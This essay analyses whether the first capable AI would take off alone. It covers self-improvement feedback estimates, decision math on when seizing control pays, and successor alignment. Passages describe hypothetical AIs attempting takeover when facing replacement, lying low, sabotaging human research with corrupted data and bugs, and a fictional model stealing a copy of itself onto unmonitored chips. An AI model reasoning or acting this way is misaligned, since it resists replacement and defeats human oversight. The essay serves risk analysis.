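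They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. The feedback would therefore sustain itself if a 4.5-point gain also doubled research effort, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

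Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would raise research effort by a little under half. If the numbers of people and chips stayed fixed and one doubling took six months, the next two would take about 8 and 11 months.

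That puts the feedback below the threshold, but the result is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, but they also list several other estimates. The table shows how their threshold changes with the estimate if research effort still triples annually and everything else stays the same.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
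|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of building a model. If that figure and the fourfold gain in productivity are both correct, the feedback has already passed the threshold. Both figures may well be too high, but the calculation can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration with much confidence.

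The 9 percent figure is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent rate would be about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold even on the threefold estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Other evidence also suggests that AI is contributing more to research, though none of it directly measures how much faster AI is improving as a result:

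- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since AI may simply write longer programs.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.
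- Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, much less than Anthropic's staff did.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that goes to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

OpenAI's figure measures only what goes into research, so it doesn't show that AI researchers have become far more valuable, though they may have. If research effort is now growing much faster than before and algorithms are improving only at the old pace, the return to research has fallen.

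### Accelerations that stop

Even a self-sustaining feedback loop might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the training process than others. Suppose that two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step 10 times as efficient cuts the total cost to 55 percent of the original, and making it 100 times as efficient cuts it to 50.5 percent. Overall efficiency can't double, however much AI improves that step. Some steps are also close to a natural limit. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double that use.

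A spurt like this would be a small burst of self-improvement that never grew into a large one. It would most likely happen in work whose results are quick and easy to check, such as making a model run faster, because an AI can try thousands of variations and keep the best. New model designs are harder to judge because a developer may have to train a large model to test one.

The same difference could hide a real acceleration from most people. AI might become far better at optimising algorithms, writing software and doing mathematics while improving only slowly at messier work. Christiano proposed calling a takeoff gradual if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky objected that regulation and slow adoption could keep economic growth ordinary until very late. If the feedback mainly improves AI's ability to do AI research, people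 watching the economy may get little warning, even if the research speeds up gradually.

Self-improvement can also grow through revenue. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can make an acceleration self-sustaining when software improvements alone are too weak. But the loop depends on customers, investors and chip factories, so it is slower than rewriting software and harder to keep secret.

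### A new kind of AI

All these estimates are based on kinds of AI that already exist. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that large language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, will not develop into superintelligence, and that a different kind of AI will. He thinks it quite plausible that such a system could go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability very quickly, perhaps in the hands of a small team. He acknowledges that most safety researchers consider this extremely unlikely or already refuted.

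His view suggests an answer to Christiano's question about the isolated civilisation. One participant in the debate compared Yudkowsky's idea of AI to a steam locomotive with a missing part. People can push it at 1 kilometre an hour, but once they fit the part, it accelerates to 100, passing through 20 only on the way up. An AI that lacked some essential ability might likewise contribute almost nothing to its own improvement until somebody added that ability.

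Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made a related point in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. He thinks the more important question is whether progress comes from existing systems getting better or from new systems that improve much more steeply from the start. He doesn't think the main disagreement is about whether a single system learns in leaps. His example of a new system is AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose designers rebuilt the architecture of an earlier one instead of just training it for longer.

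Suppose today's best AI scores 100 on some test and gains 10 points a year. Somebody starts work on a new design whose score starts at 1 and doubles every month. After six months it scores 64 and still looks unimpressive next to the older system's 105. Two months later it scores 256, about 15 years ahead of the old trend. Both systems improved smoothly, but the best available score suddenly rose far above its trend. Anyone who watched only the leading systems would have had a few weeks' warning, instead of the eight months available to someone who followed the new design from the start.

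Estimates of r for language models are weak evidence of how a new design would behave. Its developers might find many easy improvements that nobody had looked for, and they could use chips and AI researchers already funded through the older technology. A new design might therefore start with a much higher r than language models have now.

One researcher who replied to Byrnes gave only about a 3 percent chance to an extreme version of his scenario, in which a small team using the equivalent of fewer than 32 Nvidia H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. He thought the huge investment in AI counted somewhat against Byrnes's view, since people who expected gradual progress had predicted it and Yudkowsky had not. He also expected early versions of any new technology to work badly. But he gave higher odds to a sudden advance worth at least two years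 of AI progress, with about a 10 percent chance of one before AI fully automates AI research and about a 20 percent chance of one before AI becomes vastly superhuman. He thought more AI-driven research made such an advance more likely. Existing AI could therefore set off a jump by finding a new design that improves abruptly, even if its own improvement is gradual.

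## What would a system gain from taking off alone?

The incentive argument's second premise is that the first system able to start a takeoff gains from keeping it local. That depends on the system's goals, its chance of success and what it would get by advancing alongside others. A system might also hesitate because its improved version could have different goals, but we assume for now that it can improve itself safely.

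### Why control would be useful

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The superintelligent will* that an AI of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, but that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate goals. For example, an AI with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of curing diseases would both benefit from more computing power, and neither would achieve much if someone switched it off.

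Sole control would give a system all the computing power there is and leave nobody able to switch it off. It would also end competition, which might otherwise change the system's goals. If thousands of evenly matched AIs competed for scarce resources, each could gain a slight edge by giving up a little of its original goals, and after enough rounds little of them might be left.

These shared intermediate goals may be less common than Bostrom thought. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and uses decision theory to predict what it would do. He finds some general biases in its choices, but he doesn't think the agent is more likely than not to preserve itself or acquire resources. One objection is that his models leave out actions meant only to put the agent in a better position later, such as taking off alone. But even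 if control would be useful for most goals, seeking it might not be worth the risk.

### Sharing or gambling

Suppose that a system that tries to take off alone gains control of everything if it succeeds and is left with nothing if it fails. Let q be the probability that it succeeds, and let s be the share of the world's resources that it could be sure of in a shared takeoff. To succeed alone, the system has to get far ahead and then turn its lead into control. If each step has a one-in-three chance, q is about 11 percent.

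If twice the resources are twice as good for the system, an attempt is worth making when q is greater than s. If value grows with the square root of resources, so that a hundred times the resources are only ten times as good, q has to be greater than the square root of s. A third kind of system might need only 0.1 percent of the world's resources to achieve its goal completely. The table shows how high q has to be for each.

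| Sure share (s) | Value proportional to resources | Value follows the square root | Needs only 0.1% of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 71% | Never worth it |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | Never worth it |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | Never worth it |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

With a sure share of 1 percent and an 11 percent chance of success, the first system expects eleven times as much from going alone. The second is nearly indifferent, and the third would risk everything for resources it can't use.

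However, a goal can require control even if achieving it takes few resources. A participant in Grace's reading group on *Superintelligence* gave the example of an AI that leaves society alone except to prevent murder, extensive torture and the destruction of society. Enforcing those rules might take very few resources, but the AI couldn't do it by running 1 percent of the world well. The same participant thought that a rapid takeoff would make strategic sense for an AI with almost any goals, including unselfish ones.

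Unselfish goals can also reduce the gain. Suppose the system values resources held by others 90 percent as much as its own, because the others want nearly the same things. Suppose also that q is 30 percent, s is 1 percent, and the others get everything if the attempt fails. Going alone is then worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 93 percent of the best possible outcome, while sharing is worth 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9, or about 90 percent. Going alone is still better, but by about 3 points, compared with 29 for a system that cares only about its own share. If the attempt would destroy a tenth of the world's resources whether it worked or not, the system with shared goals would do better to cooperate. The selfish system would still go alone, since it would expect 27 percent instead of 1.

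### Would it use the advantage?

In *Decisive strategic advantage*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the US nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 to ask what holds people back from seizing control and whether the same things would restrain an AI. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike during those years. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted.

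One restraint is that people and governments get less and less out of extra resources. Bostrom notes that people rarely bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state won't usually risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of ten times as much. An AI's goals might not have diminishing returns. But Bostrom's example bets only break even on average, so even a slightly cautious actor would refuse them. A solitary takeoff could offer far better odds, which some governments might accept too.

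People also follow rules against certain acts, settle for outcomes that are good enough, or act as they think someone in their position should. Bostrom sees no reason an AI must do any of this. But developers try to train AI systems to follow rules and play particular roles, so the first system able to take off may well have similar habits, though it is unclear whether they would survive a takeoff.

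Conspirators also have to worry about each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 can exclude the other 15. Everyone has some reason to keep the existing rules, because anyone might be excluded later. A single unified AI doesn't have this problem, but a thousand copies of a model might if their goals depended on the instructions each had received.

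The last restraint is the harm a takeover would cause. Conquering the world with the nuclear weapons of the 1940s would have killed enormous numbers of people. Bostrom points out that an AI with a large enough technological lead might be able to disarm everyone without hurting anyone, or persuade most of the world to disarm voluntarily. A system that cared about people might then have little reason to hold back.

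Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to see its situation more clearly than human revolutionaries do, and so to be less afraid that its plans will fail. But the system in steven0461's argument has to choose before its takeoff, when it isn't yet superintelligent. *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World* (2023) compares the first such systems to a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. They might be better than governments at influencing public opinion, where they can learn from quick feedback, but worse at predicting the course of a war, which they can't practise. The essay concludes that some AI will probably believe it can take over the world before any AI actually can.

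The choice therefore depends on the system's estimate of q. If each of ten systems independently had a 20 percent chance of badly overestimating its prospects, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one of them did. That makes an attempt more likely, but not a successful local takeoff, because the system that tries first may be the one that has overestimated its chances the most.

### Systems that expect to be replaced

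All this assumes the system has a share to lose. AI companies regularly replace their models, and a model about to be retired may expect almost nothing from a shared takeoff. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes a model that has just finished training and is going through safety tests. It has its own goals, expects its developer to train a version with different ones, and can't rule out that a competitor has already built something better. The post concludes that such a model might do best to attempt a takeover even if the attempt would very probably fail.

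Waiting would normally improve a system's chances. Suppose an attempt has a 5 percent chance of success today and would have a 60 percent chance in a year. If the system has an even chance of surviving the year unchanged, waiting gives it a 30 percent chance of success. If it is 95 percent sure that its developer will replace it within the year, waiting gives it only a 3 percent chance, which is worse than acting now.

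*Can the AI afford to wait* lists several ways a model could lose its chance to take over. Further training might change its goals by accident, or its developers might change them deliberately. The company might also abandon the model because another one became the state of the art, or because the board fired the chief executive. The essay suggests that the least capable AI with a reason to attempt a takeover may therefore be weaker than people expect.

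But a model that expects its successors to share some of its goals has more reason to wait. In the last example, suppose that being replaced would still lead to a future worth 10 percent of what the model could achieve by winning. Waiting is then worth 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 10, or 12.5 percent, and is again better than acting at once. *A “weak” AGI* notes that a model like this might lie low and hope that people will eventually build a stronger AI with goals close to its own.

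The threat of being replaced gives a system a motive to take off alone, but doesn't make it more capable of doing so. A model willing to try with a 5 percent chance of success will probably fail, and the failure might alert people to the danger. A system with good prospects has less need to hurry, unless it thinks a rival will soon catch up.

### When trying and failing is cheap

A failed attempt need not leave a system with nothing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race between attack and defence, first assuming that the leading AI always attacks and then considering one that weighs its options. They find that if failing is no worse than never having tried, even the slightest chance of success justifies an attack. A severe punishment for failure makes an attack harder to justify. If failure would be as bad for a system as half the world's resources would be good, value is proportional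 to resources, and the system is sure of a 1 percent share without attacking, then q, the chance of success, would have to be above 34 percent. It would only have to be above 1 percent if failure left the system with nothing.

This makes trying to get ahead less risky than trying to seize control. A system that improved itself as fast as it could for a month, and found its rivals still close behind, might keep the same 1 percent it would have had anyway. A failed attack would be much harder to recover from, since other AIs could refuse to trade with the system and governments might retaliate. Trying to get ahead, the first step towards a solitary takeoff, could therefore be attractive to a system that would never risk the second step, an attack. It would be less attractive if rivals couldn't tell the two apart and treated any sudden burst of self-improvement as preparation for an attack.

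Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the leader is confident that its rival is months behind, that an attack takes days to prepare and that a defence takes about half as long. The leader puts its chance of winning at 92 percent or more. At 92 percent, a system that values resources in proportion to their amount would attack unless sharing gave it more than 92 percent of everything. A more cautious system, which values resources in proportion to the square root of their amount, would attack unless sharing gave it more than 85 percent. The probabilities are illustrative, but they show that caution makes little difference when victory is nearly certain.

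Two AIs attacking each other's computer systems might well be in this position at first. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1 percent chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker is using. If the defender has found 90, the chance is 90 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest that attackers have the advantage when both sides have invested little, and that defenders may gain it when both invest more. An early leader facing unprepared rivals would have the best chance of ending up alone.

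The leader's prospects get worse if it has many rivals or can't tell whether it is in the lead. If it has an independent 92 percent chance of defeating each of five rivals, its chance of defeating them all is 66 percent. If it also thinks it has an even chance of being ahead, and would fail if it were not, its estimated chance of success falls to 33 percent. Suppose the alternative is for all six systems to share the world equally. A system that values resources in proportion to their quantity would still attack, because it needs only a 17 percent chance of success. A system that values resources by the square root of their quantity needs 41 percent, so it would not attack.

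Uncertainty also makes defence more valuable, since an undefended AI loses everything if a leader it hasn't detected attacks it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect systems in this position to put more resources into defence and fewer into attack. If they do, q falls for every system.

### The case for trade

Hanson argues that it matters more for powerful AIs to keep the law than to share human values, because law already lets people with very different aims live and trade with one another peacefully. In his picture of a takeoff, each AI depends on many others for tools, data and services, so one that cut itself off would have to replace all of them. Grace similarly argues that the inventor of writing might have thought of it as the key to rapid self-improvement, but would probably have achieved very little by keeping it secret in order to seize power.

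In an online discussion of a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, one commenter argued that rational parties usually do better by negotiating than by fighting, because war is risky and destroys things both sides want. The commenter pointed out that economic models of war already assume the parties care nothing for each other, and still don't predict constant war. High intelligence also gives an AI less power when everyone else has intelligent AIs, just as a gun gives its owner less power when others have guns. The commenter expected AIs to accumulate wealth lawfully, perhaps until people received less than 1 percent of the world's income but still lived well.

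AIs as a group could do very well while a single system might still get little. If 1,000 independent systems divided 99 percent of the world's income equally, each would have about 0.1 percent. A system that valued resources in proportion to their amount would do better to try taking off alone if that gave it more than about a 0.1 percent chance of getting all the income, unless it could negotiate for a larger share.

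A strong system could probably gain a large share of the world's resources by agreement, without fighting. Suppose it had a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. It would expect to get 48 percent of the world's present resources from fighting, and everyone else would expect 32 percent. Any agreement that gave the system between 48 and 68 percent would be better for both sides. If its chance of winning were only 10 percent, that range would be 8 to 28 percent.

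A system that intends to trade therefore also has a reason to pull ahead first. It could get a better deal without attacking if the others believed it would win a fight. The case for trade is a good reason to doubt that the systems would go to war, but there is less reason to doubt that they would race for the lead.

### Bargains with a stronger party

Agreements like this can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win a war. Another commenter in the discussion of Dung's paper gave an example in which the AIs put their chance of victory at 99 percent and the people put their own at 50 percent. Even if a war would destroy a fifth of everything, the AIs would want at least 79 percent of the total and the people at least 40 percent, which adds up to more than 100 percent. They could reach a deal only if the war would destroy about a third or more.

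The commenter who gave this example also pointed out that economists still disagree about why wars happen, and saw no strong reason to defer to their models. The first commenter replied that a war caused by such a misjudgement was plausible, but doubted it was likely by default, since people also misjudge one another's strength and most of them aren't fighting at any given time. Dung thought that a powerful, unified agent with no concern for others would probably try to take control, but that the outcome would be hard to predict if the agent's goals overlapped with other people's or if it had trouble coordinating its parts.

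A stronger party may also break its promises. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon's work on the causes of war, argue that the weaker AI has no reason to make concessions if the leader can take them and attack anyway. The problem gets worse if the leader is growing stronger. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and the leader's chance of winning would rise from 60 percent this year to 95 percent next year. Next year the leader could expect 76 percent of the original stakes from a war, so it would have no reason to accept less, and the others could keep at most 24 percent. The others would expect 32 percent from fighting now, so they might attack first, even though both sides would prefer an agreement that lasted.

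Courts and contracts can solve this problem only while they can punish whoever breaks the agreement. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that an AI with a decisive advantage could make formal checks practically irrelevant. A system might want to take off alone for that reason, since it would no longer need anyone's permission or have to trust anyone's promises. Existing institutions are therefore most likely to restrain it before it gets far ahead.

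They might still persuade it not to try. If an AI could own property, make enforceable contracts and be confident that its developer wouldn't erase it or change its goals, s would be higher and more secure. A system that could meet its goals with a modest share would then have almost nothing to gain from a gamble, but one that wanted as much as possible would still compare that share with having the whole world.

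### Which systems the premise fits

The premise is most convincing for a unified system that wants as many resources as possible, has goals that others don't share and thinks it has a good chance of winning. It also fits a system that has a poor chance but expects to lose everything soon, although its attempt will probably fail. It is much weaker for a system that needs little, trusts its rivals to respect its share or wants roughly what they want.

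Distrust can give even a modest system a reason to go alone. Suppose a system needs only 0.1 percent of the world's resources and is sure to get it unless an ambitious rival takes over first. If it thinks the chance of such a takeover is 40 percent, sharing is worth 60 percent of the best outcome, and a solitary attempt becomes worthwhile once q is above 60 percent. If it could cut the danger to 5 percent by building good defences with few resources, q would have to be above 95 percent. Such a system's gain from taking off alone therefore depends largely on whether it can protect itself in other ways.

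## Why might a system decline to improve itself?

The incentive argument assumes that the first system able to take off is willing to improve itself. Writers on AI risk usually assume the same. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, lists self-improvement among the goals that help an AI achieve almost any other goal, since a more capable AI is more likely to succeed.

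However, an improved system might have different goals. An AI whose only goal is to cure diseases could build a much smarter successor whose only goal is to prove theorems. The successor would have a reason to take over its maker's computers. The first AI therefore has to ensure that its successor keeps its goals, which is the problem of successor alignment. People face much the same problem with AI and haven't solved it. An AI that can't solve it either may decline to improve itself.

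### A paperclip maker's dilemma

The economist Joshua Gans modelled this problem in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He starts with a "jungle economy", in which stronger agents can take everything weaker ones have. Taking things uses up no resources, and the weak can't band together. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips starts with no strength. It can use resources to become stronger, and each gain in strength lets it rob more people. If the next person's property is always worth more than the strength needed to take it, the AI continues until it owns everything.

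In a hypothetical case, the AI and ten people each own 10 tonnes of metal. Each person is one step stronger than the last, and the AI uses 4 tonnes to become one step stronger. It uses 40 tonnes in total, takes the people's 100 and ends up with 70.

Gans then makes two assumptions about how the AI would become stronger. The first, A1, is that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specific goals, because specialists learn faster than generalists. The second, A2, is that becoming more powerful requires the ability to accumulate power. Under these assumptions, the paperclip AI can become stronger only by switching on a second AI whose goal is to gain power.

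In Gans's model, anyone who switches on an AI has a control problem if three conditions hold:

- The AI and its maker have different interests.
- The AI wants more resources than its maker and everyone weaker than its maker own between them.
- The AI is stronger than its maker.

An AI built to gain power meets all three. It spends whatever it has on more power, takes the paperclip AI's metal along with everyone else's, and gives nothing back. In the example, the paperclip AI would go from 10 tonnes to none, so it leaves the power specialist switched off. This is Gans's Proposition 3, that no AI will activate a power specialist unless it is one itself. He concludes that AIs that decline to activate one would stay too weak to take resources and would have to trade for them.

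Gans doubts that it would work for the paperclip AI to build a specialist whose goal was to gain power and then hand over what it gained. The specialist would have to stop once it had done its job, but it could never be certain that nobody would need it again. It would therefore have a reason to stay switched on and keep gathering power, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips.

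The proposition treats the loss as certain. If the specialist might hand over all 70 tonnes, the paperclip AI would do better to switch it on whenever the chance of that was above one in seven. The result also requires the paperclip AI to have something to lose, which depends on people trading with it. In a strict jungle, they would rob an AI that had no strength. An AI that expected its developer to replace it soon would also have less to lose.

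Gans's model allows more self-improvement than this result might suggest. The paperclip AI will switch on research specialists, because they cannot take its resources and it can withhold resources from them. A system could therefore get far ahead of its rivals in technology and still refuse to build anything that could seize control. But an AI that could greatly advance AI research would probably not be so harmless.

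The result also fails if an AI can improve without building a separate specialist. If the paperclip AI can learn to gain power while still wanting paperclips, there is no second AI with different interests, so the paperclip AI takes the 70 tonnes. Gans says his paper can't answer whether an AI can reprogram itself and stay committed to its original goals, but he identifies this as the question AI researchers and philosophers need to settle.

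### Why copying an objective doesn't copy the goals

Law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that even an AI that rewrites itself should worry about its goals. He says readers can take his talk of what AIs fear or want as a metaphor.

An AI's successor could compete with it even if both have the same objective function, the formula developers use to score an AI's behaviour in training. The AI could copy this formula into its successor, which seems to be an advantage over people. But if the formula gives an AI credit for the paperclips it makes, the successor would get credit only for its own. The two would then compete for metal, and the successor would be better at getting it.

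The AI could instead give both systems a shared score, so that they gained and lost together. It could also retrain itself and become the successor. Salib thinks these plans would probably fail too, because the AI may not care about the scoring formula at all. Training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, so an AI can learn to value something that only accompanied high scores. An AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal into the right shape. Its successor, trained with the same formula, might discover that casting is faster and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider it a failure because it did no bending.

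Salib gives a real example from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world, where each chest required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful. When they later gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. It had apparently learned to value the keys as well as the chests.

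He expects this to be the normal result of training. Many different goals lead to the same behaviour during training, so an AI is likely to hit on a goal other than its score first and then build on it. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. A person deciding what to do in the morning gets further by thinking about food than about the number of descendants they will have. An AI that pursued its score directly might also look for ways to cheat, and developers throw out systems they catch cheating.

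The AI can't copy just its learned goals in place of the formula, because they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Copying all the numbers would preserve the goals exactly, but the copy would be no more capable than the original. Any training that improved the copy could also change its goals.

### Six possible orders

According to Salib, whether an AI improves itself depends on when it acquires three abilities: seeing the risk in a more capable successor, improving itself, and aligning the improved version. He works out what would happen under each possible order.

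| Order of abilities | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improvement, seeing risk, alignment | Improves until it sees the risk, then stops to work on alignment |
| Improvement, alignment, seeing risk | Improves at once and never has to stop |
| Seeing risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment |
| Seeing risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can improve itself |
| Alignment, seeing risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it can |
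| Alignment, improvement, seeing risk | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely. To see the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to be an expert in machine learning. He expects alignment to come last because most ways of building a more capable AI don't preserve the goals of the AI that builds it, so an AI looking for a safe method would probably find several unsafe ones first.

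People fit this pattern. Most can understand the threat in *Terminator 2*, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, the best-known language model when Salib was writing, could easily explain why an AI might fear a stronger AI, but didn't seem very good at machine-learning research.

If the third order is right, AIs of roughly human ability will understand the danger of improving themselves before they can remove it. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time near the human level, at least "if AIs have their way".

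He also argues that an early solution to alignment would be reassuring. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon as well. But easy alignment would weaken the incentive argument, because it would remove an AI's main reason to hold back. An AI that can reliably pass on its goals can take off without risking them, whether or not people like those goals.

The order is less certain if an AI can improve itself without understanding what it is doing. With enough computing power, it could try thousands of changes to its code and keep whatever raised its test scores. Salib accepts that this could happen but expects it to work less reliably than deliberate research.

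### Seeing the risk and taking it anyway

An AI that sees the risk of improving itself may still accept it, because improvement also has benefits. Salib shows that the risk exists but doesn't compare it with the benefits in detail.

The earlier system, which values resources in proportion to their amount, can accept a sure share of 1 percent or go alone, with an 11 percent chance of getting everything if its goals stay intact. If a successor with different goals would be worthless to it, it should go alone as long as its chance of keeping its goals is above 9 percent. If the sure share were 10 percent and the chance of success 30 percent, it would need at least a one-in-three chance of keeping its goals.

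The systems most inclined to attempt a takeoff alone are also the most likely to risk building a successor that doesn't share their goals. But a successor might keep some of those goals and lose others, which would make building one less dangerous.

Some AIs might not want to keep all their goals. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that has to decide between conflicting drives and might conclude, on reflection, that it would rather not have one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to repair what it regards as its own flaws, and think that AIs that can improve themselves "probably will".

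### Safer ways to improve

A system might also reduce the danger by improving itself in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that AIs as capable as people would at first face a problem much like ours, because they could start by building a successor only slightly more capable than themselves. If people had made those AIs trustworthy, the AIs could try the same method on the next generation.

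Small errors can accumulate, however. If each of fifty steps has a 1 percent chance of changing the system's goals unnoticed, the system has about a 61 percent chance of keeping its goals through all fifty. With a 0.1 percent chance per step, this rises to 95 percent. Whether small steps make self-improvement safe therefore depends on how well the system can check them.

A backup would help only if the system discovered the change before the new version took charge, because the new version would not want to give up its own goals by restoring the old one. The original could avoid this by confining each new version and testing it before giving it any power, as developers try to do with AI. These precautions would take time and might still miss a successor that behaved well only during tests.

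Testing also gets harder as the successor gets smarter. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares people overseeing a vastly superior AI to a dog whose owner asks it whether to move to Japan or Turkey. An AI might be in the same position if its successor thought in ways it couldn't follow. If the AI improved itself only a little at a time, each version might understand the next, but the first would still have to trust much later versions that it couldn't understand.

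A system could improve itself with little effect on its goals by running on faster chips or making thousands of exact copies of itself, but Salib sees problems with both. If an AI wants to bend metal itself, each copy would also want to do the bending itself, and large groups often behave in ways that no member intended. Better hardware might require a chip factory, which people would probably notice. Running a thousand times faster might even change a system's priorities, because it would find the physical world very slow to deal with.

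These objections seem less serious for an AI whose goal is an outcome in the world, no matter who achieves it. It could have each copy delete itself after finishing a task and forbid the copies to make more. It could rent or steal existing chips instead of building a factory. These methods may add less power than a better design would, but they could be enough for a takeoff.

Aligning a successor might also be easier for an AI than aligning an AI is for people. An AI could run experiments on copies of itself, restart them from the same point and compare thousands of results. It would also know that its own training method had produced at least one AI with its goals, and small variations on that method might well give similar results. Human researchers have no such starting point, because nobody has trained an AI that is known to have human goals.

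An AI's goals may also affect how hard it is to check that a successor shares them. A simple goal might be easier to check for than something like the full range of human values. AIs with goals very unlike ours could then be the first to improve themselves, while AIs with values closer to ours held back. But this advantage would be smaller if even simple goals were encoded in a complicated way.

### Rivals and developers

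Even if most AIs declined to improve themselves, one might go ahead. In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, the LessWrong user KvmanThinking (2025) argued that an AI would have to be extremely smart to improve itself without changing its goals, and that an AI that smart could probably take over the world without improving itself. One commenter imagined 100 AIs, 99 of which refuse to build a successor because it probably wouldn't serve their goals. The last one builds it anyway, because it either doesn't care or wrongly thinks it has solved the problem.

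If each of 100 independent systems had a 99 percent chance of declining to improve itself, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one went ahead. If they were all copies of one model and always decided alike, the chance would be only 1 percent. The world's AI systems may well be very similar, so refusals could be much more stable than the 63 percent figure suggests, but anything that changed one system's decision would then change the others' too.

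KvmanThinking replied that any AI with goals would care whether its successor shared them. The other commenter was unconvinced and pointed to today's AI agents, which are language models that use tools repeatedly until they finish a task. An agent asked to speed up a piece of code will rearrange the operations and test the result, but it is very unlikely to consider whether the code will help train a rival AI. Other commenters doubted that an AI capable of building a successor must have stable goals, since language models seem to value different things in different contexts. A system like this could contribute to a takeoff without considering what it might lose.

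Salib thinks AIs could agree to hold back more easily than people can. They might show each other their code or, if they were copies, predict each other's decisions. There would also be very few of them at first. He suggests the situation may be a stag hunt, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. If he is right, AIs mainly need to reassure each other. This would be harder if one of them thought it could align its successor and the others didn't.

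A cautious leader can also lose its lead. Suppose it is four months ahead of a rival and capability doubles every six months, but the leader's safety checks add two months to each doubling. A rival that skipped the checks would draw level after two doublings. Unless its lead was long enough to cover the delay, a leader would have to choose between its position and its goals.

AIs might also prevent anyone from building a successor. Salib suggests that they might corrupt the data of human research teams, add bugs to their code or lead them into dead ends with false results. A system that couldn't align a successor would gain from slowing everyone down, at least until it had solved the problem, which is the opposite of the incentive steven0461 described.

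Developers may not give their systems much choice, though. One answer to KvmanThinking pointed out that the makers of an AI that can improve itself will have it do so. They can change a system that refuses, or replace it with one that doesn't. Their written rules may also discourage refusal. *SIGMA* (2026) quotes rules that a model should not influence its own training without approval, and should not sabotage tasks or secretly withhold effort. A model that followed both rules wouldn't start improving itself without approval, but it also wouldn't secretly obstruct a company that told it to work on its successor. It might still refuse openly, since the second rule covers withholding effort only when it is done in secret.

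### An AI that takes over first

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a story about an AI that can't align its successor. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic trains a powerful model named Sable, which steals a copy of itself and runs it on 2,000 chips that Galvanic doesn't monitor. Sable then tries to improve itself but finds that training would alter its goals, and it isn't smart enough to redesign itself by hand.

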